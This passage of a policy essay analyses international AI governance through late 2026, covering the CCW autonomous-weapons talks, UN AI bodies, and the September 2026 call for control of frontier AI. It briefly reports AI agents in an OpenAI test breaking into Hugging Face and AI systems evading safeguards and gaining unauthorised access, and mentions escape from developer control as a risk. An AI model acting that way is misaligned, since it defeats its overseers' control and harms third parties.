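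New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that favoured secure and trustworthy AI and wider access to its benefits, again through voluntary measures. The number of signatories had about tripled since Bletchley, and the subject had broadened from the dangers of the most capable models to what AI could do for economies and public services. The organisers had planned a summit every six months, but the gaps after Seoul were nine months and then a year.

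### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN track for civilian AI began in September 2024, when governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Guterres's advisory body had recommended similar measures instead of an agency. In the Pact for the Future, adopted alongside the compact, the same governments promised to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", the wording already used in Geneva.

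The General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, by a resolution adopted without a vote. The panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report, but they may not prescribe policy. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners once a year, rather than twice as the advisory body had suggested. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It restricted both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so they cannot take up the questions that the expert group has left unresolved.

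Agreement had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have blocked the appointments, but in the Assembly it did not, and the panel could start work. Being able to proceed despite an objection helps a body that produces reports, because it can assess published evidence without every government's help. An inspectorate would still need American cooperation to get access to data centres in the United States.

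The UN therefore gave frontier AI a standing scientific body and a regular meeting, whereas supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty had received only one report and two days of consultations. But the weapons talks had a draft text with possible prohibitions, while neither the panel nor the Dialogue had a mandate to write rules.

### The call for red lines

In September 2025 a group of scientists, former politicians and other public figures asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. They wanted the agreement to be backed by robust enforcement. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced their Global Call for AI Red Lines at the opening of the General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 people and 70 organisations supported it.

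Stuart Russell, who had addressed the CCW talks in Geneva in 2015, signed the call, and his research centre at Berkeley was one of the three organisations behind it. The organisers' examples of possible red lines included both weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Most of the other prominent signatories, such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, were better known for their work on AI itself.

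The deadline was the same as the one Guterres had set for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but this does not show that the organisers took it from him. The deadline left governments about fifteen months, roughly as long as the Convention on Cluster Munitions took from launch to adoption. That process, however, began with governments that had already endorsed a ban on one type of weapon. The call for red lines left governments to choose the lines, the forum and the decision rule, all of which they would have had to settle before negotiating the wording.

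### The cost of more venues

The move to the General Assembly helped supporters of new rules on autonomous weapons because every UN member could take part and governments had to vote in public. The votes showed campaigners that the United States had changed its position, which a Russian objection might have hidden in a consensus meeting. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, told Asian and Pacific diplomats in April 2026 that the resolutions had helped to "democratize" the discussion and given the chair in Geneva a wider range of views to draw on. The resolutions created no legal duties, and by the end of 2025 Russia and the United States were both voting against them.

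Parallel talks also take up effort, as researchers at SIPRI warned, and they can produce incompatible results. The burden is heaviest on small foreign ministries. By 2026 an official following military AI might have had to cover the expert group, the First Committee, another round of UN exchanges in Geneva and the REAIM summit, and might have been responsible for civilian AI as well. The researchers also warned that governments would bring old disputes into a new forum, as happened with the American votes of 2025.

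A government can also use one forum as a reason to do nothing in another. When the Security Council first discussed AI, in July 2023, Russia questioned whether the Council was the right body and said military uses belonged in the CCW, where Russia could block any decision. The United States also defended the CCW's expert group, while promoting its own voluntary declaration. Such states can support whichever process requires least of them and still say they favour international cooperation. But having only one forum did not prevent states from avoiding commitments either. Kmentt believes some states promoted the CCW in 2016 because they knew its working methods could block progress.

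By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots cared less about the venue than Aguirre had in Vienna. It told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than where they were held, and suggested using the CCW's Article 8, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol without a consensus decision. The campaign put that majority at 65 and counted 66 parties that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, though they had not said they would use Article 8.

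## Autumn 2026: a frontier AI call in New York and a failed mandate in Geneva

On the night of 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the CCW's expert group adopted a report containing the "set of elements of an instrument" that its mandate required. In the end, no party objected. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. He called it "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

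After years of argument over definitions, the report gives the CCW an agreed description of an autonomous weapon: a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can find and choose a target and then attack it with fatal results, all without a human operator stepping in. Unlike the definition Britain once used, the description sets no minimum level of intelligence, so it covers weapons that armies could already build. It would probably exclude a missile interceptor, unless the interceptor could also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

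The legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts that the description settles much. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he points out that earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That phrase was still in the December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the expert group (GGE on LAWS). It would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. In den Bosch said that the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari thinks it could cover whole networks of sensors and computers, including some that merely might help find a target. Governments might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody considers a weapon. He expects such questions to return in any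 negotiation.

### What the expert group cut

States also agreed that humanitarian law requires human judgement and control, and that armies must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with that law. But they made substantial cuts to reach agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the main cuts and blames Russia and the United States, among others, without attributing particular cuts to either.

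States deleted the references to design and development, the stage at which engineers largely decide how closely a person will be able to supervise a weapon. They also narrowed the text from international law in general to humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict and so does not cover police use. Finally, they removed the mention of ethics. Supporters of a ban on targeting people had relied partly on ethics because other states disputed the ban's legal basis.

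The last main cut removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) had explained that these requirements, together with the draft's prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects an army cannot anticipate and limit, put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the final report still rests on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. An army can hardly meet that requirement with an unpredictable weapon, so the principle may have survived. But officials who test a weapon, or a court that later examines an attack, would have to work out for themselves the requirements that the August draft had stated explicitly.

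The group's working method made it easy to cut text late in the talks. The December 2025 draft stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could go along with a paragraph for two years and still reject it on the last day. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

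### Positions before the Review Conference

The expert group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how to continue. It left open whether the next step should be a negotiation. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted one, including 70 CCW parties. That was a majority of the parties, enough to call a conference under Article 8.

At the preparatory meeting, Austria argued that "another deliberative mandate" would not solve the problems the group had left open. Switzerland wanted negotiations on a binding instrument but would accept a combination of legally binding parts and political commitments. France could accept a negotiating mandate but was ready to settle for less. Panama saw little value in repeating the same discussions, so it wanted to cut the group's meetings to at most five days if there was no negotiating mandate. It also suggested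 exploring Article 8.

Not every state that wanted a treaty wanted to move the talks out of Geneva. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but, in the same statement, warned against moving the subject outside the convention, which it feared would deepen divisions. Campaigners' counts of states that support a treaty therefore overstate how many would join a separate process.

India wanted the group to keep deliberating and to compare how governments were applying what they had already agreed. Britain, Japan and South Korea praised the report and asked for a further mandate without insisting on negotiations. China hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. Russia said the group should remain a forum for discussion.

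### The call for control of frontier AI

World leaders gathered in New York two weeks later for the opening of the General Assembly. On Monday 21 September, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, during an OpenAI test. FLI describes both the warning and the hack in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, which also includes a statement by Aguirre (2026).

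The same day, a group of leaders headed by the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland published a one-page appeal, which appears on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that capable AI systems had recently evaded safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests:

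- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should use the mechanisms they already have and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring governments together whenever AI crosses a capability threshold.

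In requesting an institution, heads of government came close to what OpenAI's founders had suggested in 2023 and the UN's advisory body had declined to recommend in 2024. But the institution's three functions are much weaker than an inspectorate's. An institution that can "enable verification" might send inspectors into data centres, or it might only publish testing methods for national regulators to use. Convening states gives them no power over the company whose model has crossed the threshold.

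The leaders chose to base the thresholds on capability, while Aguirre and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proposed limits on compute because officials can count it before training ends. Testers can usually measure what a model can do only once it exists, so unless the institution set its thresholds well below the dangerous level, governments would meet after a company had built the model they were worried about. The call does not specify the thresholds, who would decide that a model had crossed one, or whether the assembled states would then act by vote or by consensus.

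The phrase "explore creating" commits governments to very little. Even the expert group in Geneva had a meeting schedule and a reporting deadline, and the call has neither. The call's first request is for companies to adopt "mandatory" testing, but it doesn't name the authority that would require it. Norwegian experts quickly noticed the weakness. Professor Morten Goodwin told the broadcaster NRK that the call had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*).

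### Who signed

The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A president or prime minister signed for most countries, and both signed for Finland. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Turkey and the Emirates.

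The list stayed open to other leaders, and published totals differ:

| Date | Published by | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Finnish president's office | 20 countries and the European Commission |
| 22 September | The Next Web, reporting the Dutch government's version | 21 countries and the European Commission |
| 24 September | FLI | 22 countries |

Another country may have joined each day, or someone may have counted names instead of countries. Finland appears twice, so counting each signature as a separate country gives 21 without the Commission and 22 with it.

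Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* on 22 September that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The companies that build the leading models are mostly American and Chinese, so the signatories were asking for an institution that would mainly oversee companies in countries that had not asked for it. President Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls at the Assembly that week even though France had not signed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had a separate plan to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

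Nothing in the call's text suggests that it grew out of Norway's experience of launching the separate process that banned cluster munitions. The text mentions neither autonomous weapons nor the CCW, and the institution it proposes would be open to all UN members, whereas the cluster munitions process started with states that had already accepted the goal.

### Robinson, Üzümcü and the Security Council

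Four days before the leaders published their call, a related argument appeared in TIME. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) proposed that governments treat AI as they have treated other global dangers, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat who once headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), both have long experience of international institutions.

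The two comparisons suggest rather different institutions. The IAEA sends inspectors, while the World Health Organization depends mostly on governments to report their own outbreaks. Üzümcü brought experience of the stronger model, with inspectors, from the OPCW. His involvement links disarmament to frontier AI through chemical weapons, where governments did agree on a treaty with inspectors, rather than through the talks on autonomous weapons.

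On Tuesday 22 September António Guterres gave his last address to the Assembly as Secretary-General, in which he asked for "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots. President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The United States had raised the same objection to "centralized control" over the technology in 2025, but it now applied the objection to civilian systems as well as to armies.

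The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Altman's and Delangue's companies had been on opposite sides of one such incident, when agents in a test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. The three executives' requests overlapped with the leaders' call on testing and incident reports. The American government, which has a veto in the Security Council, had given its position on an institution with any power of verification a day earlier.

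### Two campaigns by one organisation

FLI worked on both subjects that week. On Wednesday 23 September it co-hosted a forum on autonomous weapons at Nigeria House in New York. The governments of Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines also sponsored it, as did the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson. The speakers asked states to open treaty negotiations at the Review Conference in November.

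Beate Meinl-Reisinger, the Austrian foreign minister, said that the time for discussing where to act was over. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the September report "is not the ceiling, it is the floor", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, addressed the security concerns that keep many governments from giving up a weapon. He wanted rules that preserved human control while assuring states that "restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests", but he did not explain how a treaty would do that.

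The next day Aguirre, now FLI's president and chief executive, responded to the week's speeches on frontier AI. He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but thought the situation required "practical solutions". Every country, he said, should immediately do four things:

- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee before development and again before release that their systems are safe and controllable;
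- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is significant;
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- exclude from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

On 28 September, Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, responded to the leaders' call by urging governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

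FLI thus wanted an international treaty for weapons and national laws for frontier AI. In 2023 Aguirre had called for a new UN agency, but his September 2026 list does not include one. He did not explain the difference or connect his statement to the weapons campaign. One possible reason is that AI companies sell their products abroad. Even a country with no AI industry can bar unlicensed models from its market without anyone else's agreement, but it has no similar power over a foreign army.

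The halt is the demand that national laws are least able to meet. A government can keep a product off its market, but a company that uses its models to build better ones can do so inside its own laboratories. Norway or Kenya could ban recursive self-improvement without affecting any of the companies Aguirre was worried about. The threat of losing a market as large as the European Union might persuade them to stop. Otherwise a halt would depend on the American and Chinese governments, as it would under a treaty.

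The governments in the two campaigns were also mostly different. None of the six that sponsored the weapons forum is on the Finnish list of 21 September. Of the seven that formally proposed treaty negotiations before the November conference (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama), only Ireland is on it. Several signatories of the AI call had been cautious about weapons rules: Estonia and Latvia abstained on the General Assembly's resolution in 2024, and Turkey resisted a strong declaration in 2021. The separation isn't complete, because the European Commission signed for the EU, which includes Austria and Belgium, and other leaders could still add their names. But in September 2026 FLI connected the two subjects far more than governments did.

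### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Russia had held up the 2024 annual meeting in a similar way. According to Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

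A clear majority supported the Peruvian ambassador's proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording of the proposal through the closed meetings of the last two days:

| Time | Wording under discussion | What supporters of a treaty had lost |
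|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Agreement on the verb and on the legal form |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law | Most of the emphasis on new rules |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption that the result would be a protocol |
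| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of his account of the closed meetings depends on what delegates told him. But his account of the outcome is well supported. Rauf gives the same adopted wording and also attributes the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" to Russia. The Associated Press also reported that states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, in NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

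Nobody seemed sure what Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" would be, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. By then, supporters of a treaty were giving up one element after another to keep Russia and the United States in the agreement. By two in the morning they had stopped asking for a commitment to a binding text, and they still had no deal. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which comes almost word for word from the convention's full title. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

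The American role in the final hours is less clear. Løvold says both the United States and Russia chipped away at the text, and campaigners blamed both, but the objections he reports from those hours are Russian. One objection was enough, so the United States did not need to object once Russia had refused.

The adopted wording goes slightly further than earlier mandates. In 2021 the parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument. The new mandate covers the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, described the result as an agreement to start drafting, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.

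The parties still have to settle almost everything important over the next two years: whether the instrument will be binding, whether it will prohibit any weapon, and how much it will add to existing law. Even if they finish a text by 2028, any party could still object to its adoption at a further CCW meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, summed up the outcome as 128 countries agreeing to keep talking. That is a fair description of their obligations, but it omits that the group now has to write a complete text.

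### The Russian and American reasons

Both governments had set out their views at the preparatory meeting in September. Russia thought existing humanitarian law fully applied to weapons that use AI and saw no convincing argument for preventive bans or restrictions. It expected the weapons to have large advantages, some of which would help armies respect the law. It agreed that people should control them but thought each state should decide how. It also called the CCW the best possible forum and thought discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

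A government that holds these views has no reason to negotiate prohibitions, and its position is at least consistent. Its weak point is the claim that each state can choose its own form of control. If Russia and its neighbours interpret the requirement differently, each can declare its own weapons lawful. Austria had warned in September that such a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law.

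The American case was more about method. The delegation welcomed the September report and singled out the agreed description of autonomous weapons, which had "long eluded us". But it said the group needed more time on difficult questions, such as how existing law applies and when states must review a weapon again after modifying it. It asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges in which states would explain their own practice. It said these exchanges would inform "the elaboration of an instrument", and the conference adopted nearly the same phrase ten weeks later.

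Sari's analysis partly supports the American argument, because a treaty based on a description whose scope nobody can determine would cause trouble later. But time alone may not help, because governments usually settle such questions when they have to agree on a text. Austria argued that a group with no obligation to finish had little reason to settle them. The United States could also have accepted all the subgroups and extra meetings under a negotiating mandate.

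Another reason, according to the Associated Press, was that both countries wanted more freedom to develop the technology. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and attributed most of that year's casualties in Ukraine to them. Many of those drones have human pilots, so the casualties do not show how useful autonomy is. But they suggest why a major power would hesitate to restrict the next version before knowing what it can do.

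### Reactions to the conference

Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. Campaigners were angrier than UN officials about the missed deadline. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already using the technology and that delay put civilians at risk. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

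Max Tegmark made the strongest statement. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute, which he chairs, he said that states would now discuss the subject for a fourteenth year while "slaughterbots" killed civilians and spread to dangerous users. The Associated Press was more cautious, citing activists who said that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few instances but not yet on a wide scale. Tegmark also rejected the argument that international tensions were too high for new law, since governments had agreed on disarmament in hostile times before. He urged the frustrated states to take the issue to another assembly.

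He did not name the assembly. He most likely meant the General Assembly, because Aguirre had proposed it in Vienna in 2024 after calling the CCW a dead end. Yet FLI had spent the autumn seeking a mandate from the CCW. This was not necessarily inconsistent. If the CCW had opened negotiations, campaigners would have had a treaty process that included the major powers, and when it refused, they had new evidence for leaving.

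Rauf expected governments to move more slowly than Tegmark wanted. In his personal view, the states most committed to a treaty were increasingly prepared to pursue it outside the CCW, but whether they launched something like the cluster munitions process would depend on what the next two years produced. The new mandate therefore gives cautious governments the same reason to wait as the old one did from 2023 to 2026, though it may be a better reason this time because the group must produce an actual instrument. The mandate also postpones the decision until at least 2028, unless a few governments act sooner.

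### Events up to early December

The General Assembly had taken up its annual resolution on autonomous weapons before the Review Conference met. By the end of October, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had published *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The count is probably from the First Committee, where 156 states had voted for the 2025 resolution. Support therefore held up or grew a little, but the vote came too early to show how many governments would back a negotiation in New York after the failure in Geneva.

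By 5 December no government appears to have announced a separate process, the way Norway did on the last day of the 2006 conference, and no group of parties appears to have asked for a conference under Article 8.

The most prominent new demands on frontier AI came from the companies. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how, on 30 November, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the heads of several leading laboratories called within hours of one another for limits on their own industry. Amodei suggested that the US Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside the laboratories. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and thought the government should be able to block training or release. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

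Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. In 2023 they had suggested a yearly limit on the growth of capabilities, backed by an agency like the IAEA. They left the hardest part, measuring capability, to others in both proposals.

Amodei's pause addresses the danger of recursive self-improvement, which FLI had condemned Anthropic for pursuing twelve days earlier. FLI wanted governments to stop it, whereas the pause would only slow it by two or three months per model. That delay might still be substantial if companies otherwise released a new generation every few months. If one generation could greatly improve the next, evaluators would have those months to notice the problem and persuade the government to intervene.

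The companies had made similar appeals in September, beginning with an essay by Amodei on the 12th. On the 29th they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws. Anthropic had taken some steps on its own, postponing releases and delaying the training of its next model by six weeks.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. He argued that a laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and resident evaluators, but that these costs would crush the many small firms that adapt models for particular customers. Congress could answer most of his objection by exempting small developers, for example with a threshold based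 on compute. But that would also exempt models that people download and modify, which some safety advocates consider a serious danger.

Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's plan for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Burnham intended to pursue the pact through the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia and normally adopts declarations by consensus.

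## Whether the lessons of Geneva carry over to frontier AI

After the Review Conference failed to open treaty negotiations in November 2026, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere. The same reasoning seems to apply to frontier AI. If one objection can stop a weapons treaty, governments should negotiate about the most capable AI systems in a forum where no state has a veto. Anthony Aguirre of FLI called the CCW a dead end and also wanted an agency for frontier AI, but his essay on compute limits does not connect the two.

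Fabio Lauria, who runs the technology company Electe, drew a gloomier lesson in the company's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026), published seven months before the conference. He correctly predicted that the CCW would miss its deadline, and argued that the same mechanism would block every other international agreement on AI for the next decade. Dominant powers resist limits on a technology that gives them an advantage, he wrote, and international bodies then produce declarations instead of rules. If he is right, a new forum would not help much.

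### The veto and the interests behind it

Lauria blamed the consensus rule, but the six countries he listed as obstructing the talks (Russia, Israel, India, Australia, South Korea and the United States) invest heavily in autonomous weapons or have allies that do. He also thought there could be no treaty without a shared definition, but the expert group agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon that September, and Russia still refused to negotiate ten weeks later. The demand for a binding treaty was not the only obstacle either, because the majority had dropped it by two in the morning on the last night and Russia still objected.

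The General Assembly is another test case because no state has a veto there. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty probably had enough votes to open negotiations, but they held back because some Western governments didn't want a treaty without the major powers. By contrast, when three states blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the Assembly adopted the text five days later.

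These cases suggest that whether willing states get a text depends on the voting rule, but national interests still determine which states it will bind. Neither Løvold nor Lauria puts it this way, and the evidence is only a handful of negotiations. But it changes the question for frontier AI to how much a treaty among willing states would be worth.

### A treaty without the United States and China

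A country that joins the Mine Ban Treaty and clears its mines protects the people who walk there, even if its neighbour keeps a stockpile. But some of the dangers people fear from frontier AI, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped its developer's control, could reach countries that had banned the work that caused them years earlier.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), reports that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that projects in those two countries account for 90% of the risk of such a disaster. A treaty that every other country obeyed perfectly could then remove at most 10% of the risk. It might achieve even less if developers moved their projects to countries outside the treaty.

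The objection is weaker for harms that happen where people use a product. In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began generating thousands of sexualised images of people without their consent, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. A government can ban such a product or fine its maker, and the country's citizens benefit even if no other country acts. The landmine model may therefore suit rules for AI products better than rules against the catastrophes that most worried FLI. This distinction is inferred from the two kinds of harm, and none of the campaigners proposed it.

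Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, disputes the assumption that the leading powers would stay out. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Just Security, similarly argued that agreement on AI is in every country's rational interest, as it was for nuclear risks.

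Browne's argument works only if governments believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it has a strong reason to build it first, and may fear a rival's success more than a rival's accident. When the American and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At least one of the two governments was not behaving as the argument predicts.

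### Stigma and useful products

Human Rights Watch expected a weapons treaty to influence even states that never joined, because using a banned weapon would embarrass them. Such embarrassment is harder to imagine with a frontier model, since people also use it to write software or answer medical questions.

Stigma has had limited effect even on military uses of these models. In February 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic from working with its contractors after the company refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CIGI reports that the Pentagon reached a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day, and the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest. Within hours of the ban, American forces were reportedly still relying on Anthropic's model in operations against Iran.

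Supporters of a prohibition can reply that they want to stigmatise the building of superintelligence, not chatbots. In 2025 Browne joined more than 800 other prominent people in calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence is a narrower target and looks more like a weapon. But outsiders would struggle to tell a project to build it from work on next year's product, because a company can use the same staff and chips for both.

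### Consent to inspection

Inspectors can enter a data centre only if the host country has agreed to let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a treaty body that would have authority to inspect in the states that had signed, but this does not answer the objection about states that don't sign.

Wilkinson and colleagues give a different reason for each of the two main holdouts. In their view, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential training processes or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

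As they describe it, the Chinese objection does not extend to all verification. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without reading any weights. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on such methods, but it would also make developers submit code and data for medium-sized training runs. To meet the Chinese objection, a drafter might drop that requirement and accept less certainty about what the chips were doing. Neither group proposes this trade, and it would not address the American objection to international limits as such.

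### What willing states could use as leverage

Governments outside the United States and China control access to their markets. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that companies tend to push for common rules once national ones diverge too far, and compares this to the reasoning that led nearly 200 countries to adopt the same aviation standards. If several large markets required the same safety tests, American companies might ask their government to join the arrangement.

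The European Union has come closest to trying this, with mixed results. Most major AI companies agreed to follow its voluntary code on transparency, safety and security for general-purpose models. But Wilkinson and colleagues find that the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy European standards, has yet to appear in AI, so a large market can apparently influence companies without changing what their governments want.

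Regulators in those markets also have far less money than the firms they oversee. The EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act, while one industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. Many countries also depend on American or Chinese models, so excluding those models would hurt their own businesses. The companies know this, which makes the threat of exclusion less believable.

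Willing states would also need common rules to enforce, and they don't yet have them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that laws differ on whether a duty to report specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. They also differ on who must evaluate a model and whether a bad result has any consequences. Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use only absolute bans, while other countries allow some restricted activities under conditions, so an agreement written in one form would be awkward to carry out in countries that use the other. Only a handful of jurisdictions have prohibitions based on what a model can do. The leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 wanted thresholds of that kind, so most of them would have little domestic law to build on.

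Chips give more direct leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members could withhold the best chips from any country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". American controls on China show that such restrictions can hold a country back for a time but also give it a reason to stop depending on the supplier. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the most advanced chip China could buy was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

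Most of this leverage belongs to the United States, where Nvidia and AMD are based. The obvious exception is the Netherlands, which signed the September call and is home to ASML. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries to pressure the United States, it would slow the production of future chips but leave existing data centres running, and it could expect retaliation. Chip leverage therefore seems useful for keeping smaller countries from undercutting an agreement the United States supports, but much less useful for bringing the United States into one, though this is an untested judgement about power.

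### Joining late

Leading states sometimes join agreements they did not start, as Britain did with the cluster munitions convention and China with the Arms Trade Treaty. Kyle Volpi Hiebert, writing for CIGI, urges middle powers to prepare a code of conduct for autonomous weapons and preserve it until the military powers see its value.

The United States, Russia and China, however, have stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty for almost thirty years. France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, but it let both keep their nuclear weapons. Under an agreement that capped frontier AI, late joiners would have to stop doing something valuable, and the cap might no longer be useful if they joined even five years late. The precedents suggest that countries could join such an agreement late, but give little reason to expect them to join in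 time.

### A text ready for a crisis

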